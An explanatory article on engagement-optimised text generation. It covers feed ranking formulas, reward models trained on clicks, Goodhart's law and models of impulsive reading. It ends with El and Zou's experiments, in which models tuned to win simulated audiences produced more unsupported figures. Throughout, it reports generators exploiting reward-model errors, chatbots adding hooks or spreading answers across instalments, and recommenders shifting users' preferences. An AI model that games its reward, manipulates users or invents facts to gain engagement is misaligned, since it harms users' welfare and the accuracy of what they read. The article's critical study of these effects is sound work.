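# Text Generators Tuned for Likes: How Engagement Departs from What Social Media Users Want

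## How likes and clicks come to shape generated text

Engagement-optimised text generation means training a language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word), or filtering its drafts, to get more clicks, likes, replies or longer conversations. Companies and individual authors use it for advertisements, notifications, posts and the replies of chat characters. It combines two older technologies. Recommender systems, which decide which posts a user sees and in what order, supply enormous records of what people clicked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of training methods behind ChatGPT, uses such records to train a model to write more text of the kind people chose. A like shows only that somebody pressed a button, so text that gets more likes does not necessarily serve people better.

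### Engagement signals and the ranking formula

An engagement signal is a recorded user action, such as a like, a click, a reply, a share, time spent on a post, or one more turn of a chat. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defines engagement as any score built only from a user's moment-to-moment actions. A platform's managers may care about advertising revenue, contented users, perhaps even civic goals, but none of these helps a computer choose which of a few hundred posts to put at the top of one person's screen right now. Clicks do, because every post on the screen yields feedback about whether and how the user reacted. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the managers care about.

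Platforms favour different signals. YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time. Before 2012 it used click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times a video appeared, but it switched after clickbait thumbnails had spread across the site. TikTok combines likes, comments and play time, and treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal. Narayanan describes a steady drift towards using actions that take almost no effort, because there are far more of them to learn from.

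Most large feeds mix several signals. For one user and one post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability of each possible action; the platform gives each action a weight; and the feed lists posts in descending order of

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X (formerly Twitter) uses engagement-based ranking, and the documentation for its main feed lists fifteen predicted actions (X, 2026). They include likes, replies, reposts, visits to the author's profile and time spent on the post, as well as blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights. The list has a single entry for replies, so angry and grateful replies count the same.

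An invented example shows how much a feed's ranking depends on the weights given to likes and replies. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply weight 10. Users who see post A have a 0.10 chance of liking it and a 0.002 chance of replying, so its score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.002 × 10 = 0.12. For post B the chances are 0.04 and 0.02, so its score is 0.04 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.24. B ranks higher, although users are two and a half times as likely to like A. If a reply had the same weight as a like, A would rank higher, by 0.102 to 0.06. The order changes once a reply counts for more than about 3.3 likes. Platform staff choose the weights, which have varied widely (Facebook for a time counted a reshare as thirty likes). The weights also change often, as Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, a commentary on the code that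 Twitter published in 2023. Anyone who writes for such a feed, by hand or by machine, has a reason to write whatever scores well under the current weights.

### What behaviour shows about wants

The ranking formula relies on the economic idea of revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour supposedly shows that they want. A stated preference is what they say they want. *Compass* (2026), a paper on bringing feeds closer to what users ask for, notes that the two can diverge, and that feeds built from behaviour hold users longer than chronological ones do. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) adds considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, more varied options and enough self-control. It gives the example of moral outrage, which many users deplore in online argument even as they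 engage with posts that provoke it. Asking people probably gets closer to their considered preferences than counting their clicks does, though a hurried answer to a pop-up question doesn't reflect much thought either.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives an everyday example of how engagement can mislead. A party guest empties the bowl of potato chips in front of them, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest might love chips, or might be relieved if the host put the bowl somewhere else. The eating looks the same in both cases, so a kind host who takes it for enjoyment may make things worse. The paper assumes throughout that the platform wants only its users' happiness, so the problem does not depend on greed. Nor does the paper treat engagement as always a bad guide, since a host who keeps refilling the salad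 bowl does no harm.

User welfare means how well a service serves its user, according to either the user's own considered judgement or a measure of their well-being. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments of the second kind, in which people whom researchers induced to stay off social media seemed as happy as before, and in some cases happier. The two measures can disagree, so anyone making a claim about welfare needs to specify which one they are using.

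### Three routes from signal to text

User behaviour shapes generated text most directly when the platform company that records it also trains the generator. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does this for its chat characters. Training algorithms use gradients to work out how to adjust a model, and engagement metrics have none. The developers therefore built stand-in models that score each candidate reply given the conversation so far. The main one learns from curated comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer, while several auxiliary ones learn from live conversations to predict user behaviour. The developers gave behaviour the lesser role because they found it noisy even after extensive filtering.

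User feedback can also be scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that learns from the "love" reactions people attach to a chatbot's messages, which only about 0.1% of messages receive. A classifier uses up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request and the reply to estimate the probability that the reply earns a love reaction, rather than comparing pairs of replies. Separate models score helpfulness and safety, and training uses all three scores.

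An outsider can also tune a generator to do well on somebody else's platform. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, built a prototype called Walter that writes posts for the social network Bluesky. An outsider cannot easily publish thousands of test posts, so they worked from history. They picked news articles and gathered the posts that people had already written about them. From each post's engagement they subtracted its author's recent average, typically over five posts with links, because ten likes mean more for an account with 1,000 followers than for one with 100,000. A new draft then earned a reward for resembling a past success:

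reward(draft) = the highest value of (similarity to an old post × that post's success)

This method works without anyone having to like Walter's drafts. That is convenient, but it is also a weakness, because a post can closely resemble a popular one and still do badly. Krishnan and Evans report gains in quality but leave a full evaluation for later. They also acknowledge that a post may do badly because it is poor, because it was posted at the wrong hour, or because the platform's algorithm suppressed it, and that controversy or manipulation can make a post do well.

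The remaining route needs no training. People publish many AI drafts, see which ones do well, and ask the model for more in that style, so engagement shapes the text through their prompts. Narayanan writes that reach is so unpredictable for creators in general that some produce a large volume, even at lower quality, to improve the odds that a few pieces go viral each month. A language model makes this easier because each extra attempt takes almost no effort. Narayanan cites one count in which the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos get 76% of its views.

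Advertising has a formal version of the same selection. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes Meta's Text Generation tool, which rewrites an advertiser's text in several ways. The advertiser can run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system shows the ones that perform best. Meta also trained a generator for this tool on click data, so clicks influence both what the generator writes and which versions people see.

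### Training a reward model and putting it to use

Both routes that involve training need a reward model, which scores text by how well people are likely to receive it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which is to train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Paid annotators usually supply the preferences by reading two answers and picking the better one, but Jiang and colleagues use clicks instead.

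Their data came from advertisers, who were already testing several human-written texts for the same advertisement before the AI tool existed, keeping the image and target audience the same. When two versions differed only in the body text and each had at least 2,000 views, the team paired them and labeled the one with the higher click-through rate the winner. This produced about 7 million pairs. The team also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but the resulting model was worse at ordering similar texts, which was what they needed it to do.

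The reward model gives each text a number, r. A standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula, converts two such numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted probability that one text beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. At the start of training, the model's scores are meaningless. For each pair, the training algorithm computes a penalty, −log P(winner beats loser), using the natural logarithm. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the actual winner one point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point lower. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty, and over millions of pairs the scores come to reflect whatever distinguishes high-click texts from low-click ones, which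 may be a clear offer or an exclamation mark.

Developers can then use the scores in several ways. The simplest is best-of-n selection, in which they generate n drafts, score them all and publish the top one. The generator does not change, and a larger n makes the selection stricter. Fine-tuning on winners adds a step, training the generator to reproduce the highest-scoring drafts so that its ordinary output moves towards them. Some writers call best-of-n selection "rejection sampling", but Lambert reserves that name for the full cycle of generating, scoring and fine-tuning.

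Reinforcement learning makes the loop continuous. The generator writes a text, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring texts more probable and low-scoring ones less so, over and over. In the Meta system the quantity to maximise was, on average over the texts the generator wrote,

r(text) − β × drift − α × length

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The higher β is, the closer the generator stays to its original way of writing and the less it changes to raise its score. The length term counters the model's tendency to write advertisements that are too long. The drift penalty makes particular sense here because the reward model learned only from advertisements that people wrote, so there is less reason to trust its scores as the generator's text moves further from such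 writing.

### Two gaps between the score and the user

A text with a high score can fail the user in two ways, which need different remedies. The reward model may mispredict engagement (the prediction gap), or it may predict engagement correctly when engagement is a poor measure of the user's welfare (the welfare gap).

The prediction gap can be wide even with a great deal of data. The reward model of Jiang and colleagues picked the text with more clicks in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% by chance. When they trained the generator against it, the score kept rising, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. This is called over-optimisation, and it happened because the generator had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human labelling to choose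 an earlier version of the generator. Fresh click data on the generator's own output would narrow the gap further, as would A/B tests, which randomly give some users one version and the rest another.

None of this closes the welfare gap, because even a perfect prediction of clicks doesn't show whether people wanted what they clicked on. A better reward model helps when engagement and welfare rise together, but when they diverge it may do more harm than a poor one, because the generator gets better at producing text that people click on and regret. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure made into a target tends to stop being a good measure, applies to both gaps. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are what advertisers ultimately want but are too rare to learn from easily. Even a model of purchases would represent what the advertiser wants,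 since the training includes no data on whether the buyer is glad a month later.

Tuning text for engagement may harm more than user welfare. It may work against what users want on reflection, as when they spend an evening on a feed they meant to close. It may also make text less accurate without users objecting. None of the fifteen actions that X predicts measures accuracy, and Narayanan remarks that people who read election misinformation may love it. Finally, it may hurt people other than the user, such as the target of a cruel joke that every reader enjoyed.

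Surveys mainly reveal what users want for themselves on reflection. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), observe that platforms already supplement engagement signals with surveys, moderation algorithms and other measures, but that these still focus on the individual's experience. A/B tests can also miss effects on society as a whole. They compare users who got a change with users who did not, on the assumption that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. If the change degrades public debate for everybody, both groups are affected, and the test may find no difference between them.

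## Theory: why the most-liked text need not be the best for users

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates Goodhart's law with a campaign against rats in French-colonial Hanoi. Officials paid a bounty for each rat tail, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they would breed and supply more tails.

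*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation that breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which apply when the proxy is likes and the goal is text that readers are glad to have read.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A post's like count depends partly on how good the post is and partly on things like the hour it went up or a lucky repost by a celebrity. Anyone who picks the most-liked post is therefore also selecting for luck, and the post will usually be less exceptional than its like count. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact measure.

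Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which people observed the relationship between a measure and the goal it stands for. Among ordinary posts, those with a personal story may get more likes and also be more worth reading, but this is little evidence that a post that is one long confession would be worth reading. The true relationship may always have been more complicated than ordinary posts suggested, or it may change past a threshold, for instance when readers start to suspect that the stories are invented.

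In causal Goodhart, someone acts directly on something that used to correlate with the goal. Suppose well-researched posts tend to contain exact figures, and readers like exact figures. A generator that adds figures without doing any research will still get the likes, which makes likes a weaker sign of research. A post that asks readers to press "like" if they love their mother is a cruder case, since it only changes the number of likes.

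Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. A page owner who knows that a feed rewards replies can put a deliberate mistake in every post for readers to correct. The Hanoi rat catchers are another example.

A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because a noisy measure can stay useful no matter how strongly one selects on it. The distinctions still help in choosing a remedy. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the regressional variant looks the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for noise, while the extremal variant often appears with little or no warning.

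### Picking the best of sixteen drafts

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that for every draft

likes = value + bait

where value is how glad readers are, on reflection, to have read the text, and bait is everything that attracts likes without improving it. Let the two vary independently from draft to draft, each following a normal distribution with the same variance, and measure both in standard deviations from the average.

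A publisher who could see value directly and chose the best of 16 drafts would, on average, get a text 1.77 standard deviations better than average, the expected maximum of 16 draws from a normal distribution. A publisher who sees only likes would get a text only 1.25 standard deviations better. The standard deviation of likes is √2 times that of value, so the most-liked draft is expected to exceed the average in likes by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Value and bait contribute equally to the variation in likes, so each is expected to account for 1.25 of that difference.

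Selecting by likes therefore loses about 30% of the possible gain, but it is still far better than picking a draft at random. Having more drafts also helps. The most-liked of 100 drafts has an expected value of about 1.77, as much as direct selection would get from 16. A publisher who took the likes at face value would overestimate the winner's value by a factor of two. The Bayesian correction is to halve each draft's lead over the average, which improves the forecast but leaves the order unchanged. It would change the choice only if some drafts had noisier like counts than others.

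The analysis above assumes that bait has a normal distribution, in which enormous values almost never occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often that discrepancy is extremely large. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful, which is more likely when the tail is long.

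A small change to the example shows how the tail matters. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a trick that adds ten standard deviations of likes and no value. Among 16 drafts, the trick turns up about 15% of the time, and the winner's expected value falls from 1.25 to about 1.07. Among 200 drafts, it turns up about 87% of the time, and the expected value falls to about 0.6, because even a dull draft with the trick beats every draft without it. A publisher who generated 200 drafts would on average get worse text than one who stopped at 16. Attention on social platforms is certainly lopsided, as the TikTok count that Narayanan cites shows, but that doesn't by itself mean that the winners won through bait.

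### When more bait does harm

In the example above, bait attracts likes without making the text any worse, so even a bad selection leaves readers no worse off than a random draft would. Now let the writer choose the amount of bait, x, and let bait affect value too:

likes = 10 + 4x

value = 5 + 2x − x²

A little bait helps because an inviting first line leads people to text they will be glad they read. The squared term represents harms that grow faster than this benefit, such as exaggeration or a withheld answer.

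| Bait (x) | Likes | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 5 |
| 3 | 22 | 2 |

Likes rise by four at every step, while value rises at the first step and then falls. The like counts don't show where value peaks. At x = 2, the post has the same value to the reader as at x = 0, although it gets 80% more likes. At x = 4, the post gets 26 likes and its value is −3, so the reader would have done better to skip it.

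Someone who tested only x = 0 and x = 1 would see likes and value rise together and might expect a value of 8 at x = 3. This is extremal Goodhart, which can occur without any error in predicting likes. Here the formula for likes is exactly right at every level of bait, so the whole loss is a welfare gap. If a reward model also mispredicts likes on text unlike its training data, as happens with deployed generators, the writer may lose the likes as well. A penalty on drift from the starting model can hold x near 1, but a developer can't determine from like counts how strong to make it.

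### Why a generator can go further than a feed

A feed can only rank posts that exist. If the baitiest post available has x = 2, a feed that maximises likes will put it first, and readers will get a value of 5, the same as from a post with no bait. A generator can write a new post with x = 3 or x = 4 on whatever subject the reader cares about, and reinforcement learning can make it often use a style that hardly any human author uses. People also have reasons to limit the bait in their posts, such as effort or embarrassment in front of friends, while a generator limits it only as far as its developers train it to.

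Kleinberg and colleagues compare platforms that choose from a vast supply of content to a party host who can bioengineer potato chips to maximise consumption, though they say this begins to stretch their party metaphor. The comparison fits a text generator even better, because a generator makes the content itself rather than choosing from what other people have made.

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models a user who wants information for a decision, has no self-control problem, and may leave at any moment. The platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and can release information in any pattern. In this model, a platform that maximises the user's attention leaves the user no better off than if they had never visited.

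In their example, the user must choose between two actions that are equally likely to be right. The right one is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and each unit of time spent waiting subtracts 2. The user can process only so much information at once, so a more reliable message takes longer to arrive. The best message for the user arrives after 0.11 units of time on average and is right 73% of the time, for a net benefit of 0.24. The platform can instead send rarer, more thorough messages that take 0.40 units to arrive and are right 92% of the time. The user will still wait for them, because waiting is worth 0.02 more than guessing. The user's attention more than triples, while the net benefit falls from 0.24 to 0.02. In a feed, this means a stream of mostly irrelevant items with an occasional very informative one.

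The result depends on the platform's freedom to send any signal. When Hébert and Zhong limit the platform to a smaller set of signals, the user can keep some of the benefit. Existing posts are a limited set, while a generator comes much closer to free choice. Their paper is about recommendation algorithms, so applying the result to generators is an inference, but it follows from the role that this freedom plays in the result. Spreading information out isn't always bad for the user. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) finds that gradual disclosure can leave both sides better off when the user is less patient than the party seeking engagement.

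Feeds and generators also differ less over months than on one evening, because authors learn what a feed promotes. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game in which each author decides how much to invest in quality and how many "gaming tricks" to use. Both raise engagement, and tricks take less effort, but tricks make readers worse off, and readers skip any post whose net benefit to them is negative. In equilibrium, higher-quality posts contain more tricks, because readers will put up with more of them in a better post. The researchers found the same correlation in Twitter data. So a feed also shifts the supply of posts towards bait, as many authors adjust separately. Training a generator makes that adjustment in one place, and probably much faster.

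How close a generator gets to the most-liked text depends on how hard its developers search for it. Sixteen drafts from an untuned model will mostly resemble what the model usually writes.

### A reader in two minds

In the bait example, value fell because the formula made it fall. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the divergence from the way people decide to keep reading. They split the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's welfare, which makes it welfare by considered judgement. The user reads a stream of posts one at a time. Four quantities describe the situation:

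- Moreishness, p, is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes on to the next post without considering whether to stop.
- Span, q, is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still has something to gain from another.
- Value, v, is the average benefit of a post to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- The outside option, W, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one post takes.

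A session has two phases. While the reflective self is still interested, the user reads 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't stop until a post fails to catch the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

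engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

where engagement is the expected number of posts read. The reflective self foresees all this and opens the app only if utility is not negative. Otherwise both quantities are zero.

Greater span and greater moreishness both lengthen the session. As long as a post is worth more than the outside option, span adds to utility, while moreishness always subtracts from it. Here are three invented threads on the same subject, with W = 1:

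| Thread | p | q | v | Utility | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and useful | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Same thread with hooks | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Stretched out | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.25 |

Adding hooks more than doubles the number of posts read, and the user would rather have skipped all 2.75 extra posts. The stretched-out thread has no more pull on the impulsive self than the short one, but each post provides less value, so the reflective self has reason to stay longer and gets less value in total. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

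They prove that, in the model, whenever the content that maximises engagement serves users strictly worse than the best available content, it must be either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value. The platform can't tell which from session lengths, because people read more in both cases. The paper is about feeds, but the model also fits chat replies. A chatbot that ends each message with a teasing question raises p, and one that gives its answer in instalments raises q and lowers v.

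Suppose a developer keeps adding hooks to the short thread. Engagement rises until p = 0.8, where the user reads six posts and has a utility of zero. With slightly more hooks, the user stops visiting and engagement drops from six posts to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit. This would also explain why some people who announce that they are quitting a platform were among its heaviest users.

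Moreishness can come with benefits, however. If livelier writing also makes each post more valuable, say v = 3 + 2p, then utility rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, then falls, reaching zero near p = 0.88. Utility also rises and then falls in the bait example, and a rule against all enticing writing would leave readers worse off.

Engagement can also be a fairly good proxy for utility under some conditions. If no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement can lower the user's utility by only a limited amount, and Kleinberg and colleagues give a formula for the limit. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, that v stays within 0.1 of 3, and that the best content for the user keeps them reading for five posts. The loss is then at most about 1.2, out of a utility of about 10. A feed of weather reports might meet these conditions. A generator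 trained on engagement is less likely to, because training will raise moreishness wherever that lengthens the session.

### Value that clicks barely register

Optimising for engagement can serve users poorly even without bait or impulsive reading. A click indicates that a post was worth opening, but it counts the same whether the reader mildly enjoyed the post or found it very valuable.

A hypothetical platform shows two posts per screen. Every user values a popular post at 1. One user in ten is a fan of some niche subject and values a niche post at 10, but the platform doesn't yet know who the fans are. If the screen shows two popular posts, 80% of users click on one. If it shows one of each, 75% of non-fans click on the popular post, because they have less to choose from, and 95% of fans click on the niche post.

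| What the platform shows | Users who click | Average value per screen |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular posts to everyone | 80% | 0.80 |
| One of each to everyone | 77% | 1.63 |
| One of each to fans, two popular posts to the rest | 81.5% | 1.67 |

A platform that wants the most clicks on the next screen shows popular posts to everyone. Users then get less than half the value they could have had, and the platform never finds out who the fans of niche posts are. If it shows the mixed screen for a while, it loses three percentage points of clicks but learns who opens the niche posts, and can then move to the arrangement in the last row. The longer the platform expects to keep its users, the less this trial period matters. A patient platform that takes utility into account can therefore come close to the best possible result for both clicks and value.

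A patient platform that counts only clicks has a weaker motive to find the fans of niche posts. It gains 1.5 points from finding them. If fans clicked on niche posts no more often than anybody clicks on popular ones, the platform would gain nothing from finding them, even though fans value those niche posts ten times as much.

The experiment does little harm in this example because ordinary users still see a popular post. A generator that writes a single reply can't show a popular option alongside an experimental one. If its reward model was trained on all users' pooled clicks, the generator will also tend towards what the majority likes.

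### Changing what users want

The models above take people's preferences as given. A system that interacts with someone for months could also raise engagement by changing those preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that training on long-run engagement creates an incentive to do this, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. For instance, there may be more content for them, or people who hold them strongly may engage more. No one has to intend the change, since the training algorithm reinforces whatever led to more engagement later.

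They tested the idea on simulated users, because they could know users' true preferences only in a simulation. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with a long-run recommender, which was trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. Total engagement was 5.71 with the short-sighted recommender and 7.49 with the long-run one. When they scored the same choices by the preferences users had held at the start, the short-sighted recommender scored 1.99 and the long-run one −0.08. The long-run recommender had shifted users' tastes into one narrow region, where it could engage them more easily, and they ended up with content they would not have valued at the start.

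Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that steering users' preferences could increase engagement. Simulated users with certain tastes chose less randomly and so were easier to engage. The experiment therefore shows the incentive but doesn't measure how often real systems act on it, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that the results carry over to real people. In the simulation, a version penalized for shifting preferences scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 when judged by users' initial preferences.

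It is hard to say which preferences should count. Someone who comes to love jazz after a month of recommendations has also changed, and may be grateful. Carroll and colleagues concede that judging only by initial preferences would favour a system that keeps people as they are. They therefore also judge by the preferences users would have developed if they had been shown random content. By that standard, the long-run system did even worse (−1.09, against 2.01 for the short-sighted one). Surveys don't fully solve the problem, because a user whose tastes have shifted may sincerely report being satisfied.

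### Whether the threat of leaving protects users

A common reply to all these models is that people leave services that waste their time. A company that aims to keep its users for years would then have to serve them well, so pursuing retention instead of immediate clicks would keep the proxy aligned with users' interests.

Several models support the argument up to a point. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), people use a service less and less when its recommendations are regularly poor, and eventually leave. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, uses the pattern of people's returns to a platform to separate reflective from impulsive use. Immorlica and colleagues analyse a game between authors in which engagement-based ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations, which give authors little reason to add tricks. The researchers conclude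 that a platform that ranks by engagement may not keep its users in a competitive market. Once authors have adjusted, it can even end up with less engagement than a platform that rewards quality.

The Kleinberg model also shows what a platform can learn from departures. With q = 0.5 and v = 3 as before, suppose that half of the users have an outside option worth 1 and half have one worth 2. At p = 0.5 everyone is willing to visit and reads three posts on average. At p = 0.8 the users with the better alternative stay away, and the others read six. A manager who watched only session length would see it double and miss that half of the visitors had gone. The utility of those who remain has fallen from 3 to 0. If the company insists on keeping everybody, it can't raise p above 0.5, so the users with good alternatives protect those without. But total reading is the same in both cases, so if fewer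 than half of the users had the better alternative, a company that maximised total reading would let them go.

So the argument works when people notice that a service serves them badly, decide deliberately whether to return, and have a better alternative. The company must also notice who leaves and care long enough to act.

Even then, being able to leave guarantees users only a minimum. Users stay as long as a service is no worse than their next best option, which may be far worse than what the service could offer them. The reader with p = 0.8 and a utility of zero has no reason to leave. Hébert and Zhong reach the same conclusion for a fully rational user, who can leave at any time and still gains nothing from the platform.

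Competition can raise the minimum that platforms must offer users by giving them better alternatives, but it doesn't always. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) calls a service more addictive if people gain less from joining it but find it harder to stop using once they have joined. If users have attention to spare, a platform without rivals can be very addictive, and competition forces it to improve. If users' attention is fully used, a platform can grow only by taking time from its rivals, and competition makes all of them more addictive. The second case seems closer to the social media market, though the model can't establish that.

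People also return to services they don't value. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier findings that habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives can bring users back. In such cases the return rate, like other engagement signals, departs from user welfare. A similar problem arises when a user's tastes have moved towards what the system offers, because that user has less reason to leave.

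Retention is also hard to optimise. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that data on return visits are sparse and arrive late, and that each recommendation deserves at most part of the credit for a visit. The researchers therefore looked for early behaviour that predicts whether a light user will become a steady one. Their model scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they adjusted for how much each user had seen, saving items and engaging deeply with varied content remained good signs, while several shallower signals reversed direction. Such work can help a company pick better short-run signals, but these are still only proxies for continued use.

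Finally, the need to retain users puts pressure only on those who lose business when users leave, such as a company that runs its own chatbot. An advertiser or an outside author, like the operator of a bot such as Walter, benefits from a click immediately, and if readers gradually tire of the feed, the platform and everyone else who posts there share the loss.

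## Training experiments: models rewarded by simulated audiences

Researchers who test these theories usually simulate the audience, either with a language model that role-plays readers or with a formula that predicts who will share what. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a Stanford paper later accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. El and Zou trained small models to win over role-played audiences and found that false or harmful text usually became more common as well. The name comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competitions that leave everybody worse off (see *"Moloch's bargain"?* on the linguistics blog Language Log). Alexander took it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

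### El and Zou's experiment

The experiments used three tasks. For social media, a model read a news article from CNN or the *Daily Mail* and wrote a post about it. For sales, it read the description of an electronics product on Amazon and wrote a pitch. For elections, it read the biography of a candidate for Congress and wrote a campaign statement. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small models that anyone can download. In the social media task, they were instructed to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

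OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini role-played an audience of twenty characters. Their profiles came from a collection of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two posts about the same article, wrote down some thoughts, and chose one to "like".

The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, is the cycle of generating, scoring and fine-tuning that Lambert describes, here with only two drafts and a majority vote instead of a reward model. The generator also learns to reproduce the reasoning it wrote before the winning draft. Training minimises the average, over all articles, of

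loss = −log P(winning draft | article)

Choosing the better of two drafts is mild selection. If quality follows a normal distribution, the chosen draft is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the best of sixteen.

A vote doesn't reveal which part of a post worked, so El and Zou also tried a method they call text feedback. It adds a second term, which trains the generator to predict what each of the twenty characters thought of the two drafts:

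loss = −log P(winning draft | article) − Σ log P(character's thoughts | article, both drafts)

A training run takes one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so almost any marketing agency could afford one.

After training, the characters compared each trained model's posts with those of the untrained version. The paper reports the excess win rate, the trained model's share of wins minus 50 percentage points. A larger model, gpt-4o, also checked the test posts using yes-or-no questions that El and Zou call probes. One probe was whether a post contained any number missing from the article, and they label such posts disinformation. Another was whether a post encouraged or glamorised unsafe, harmful or illegal acts.

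### The social media results

| Model | Win rate against untrained version | Posts with unsupported numbers | Posts encouraging unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
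| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

With text feedback, Qwen behaved as the theory predicts. It had an excess win rate of 7.5 points, and the share of its posts with unsupported numbers rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from roughly 17 posts out of 1,024 to 49. The paper presents this as a 188.6% increase. Llama also won more often after training, but its share of posts with unsupported numbers fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57. Averaged over both models, the rate under text feedback rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. The paper reports a far larger average increase because it averages the models' relative changes, so the near tripling of Qwen's low rate outweighs the drop in Llama's higher one.

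El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. Under text feedback, Qwen again reached 4.79%, and Llama reached 5.66%. But untrained Qwen started at 2.70% instead of 1.66%, and untrained Llama at 5.86% instead of 7.78%. Untrained models have not learned from either audience, so these differences presumably reflect random variation in what the models wrote. Llama's two starting points are 1.9 points apart, nearly as much as the 2.25-point fall after training. The paper's standard deviations don't capture this variation, because they come from running the same probe three times.

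Qwen's increase under text feedback remains large despite this problem, at 77% when measured from the higher starting point. The effect of rejection fine-tuning is less clear, because it more than doubled Qwen's rate with the film characters, but the rate fell slightly with the demographic audience.

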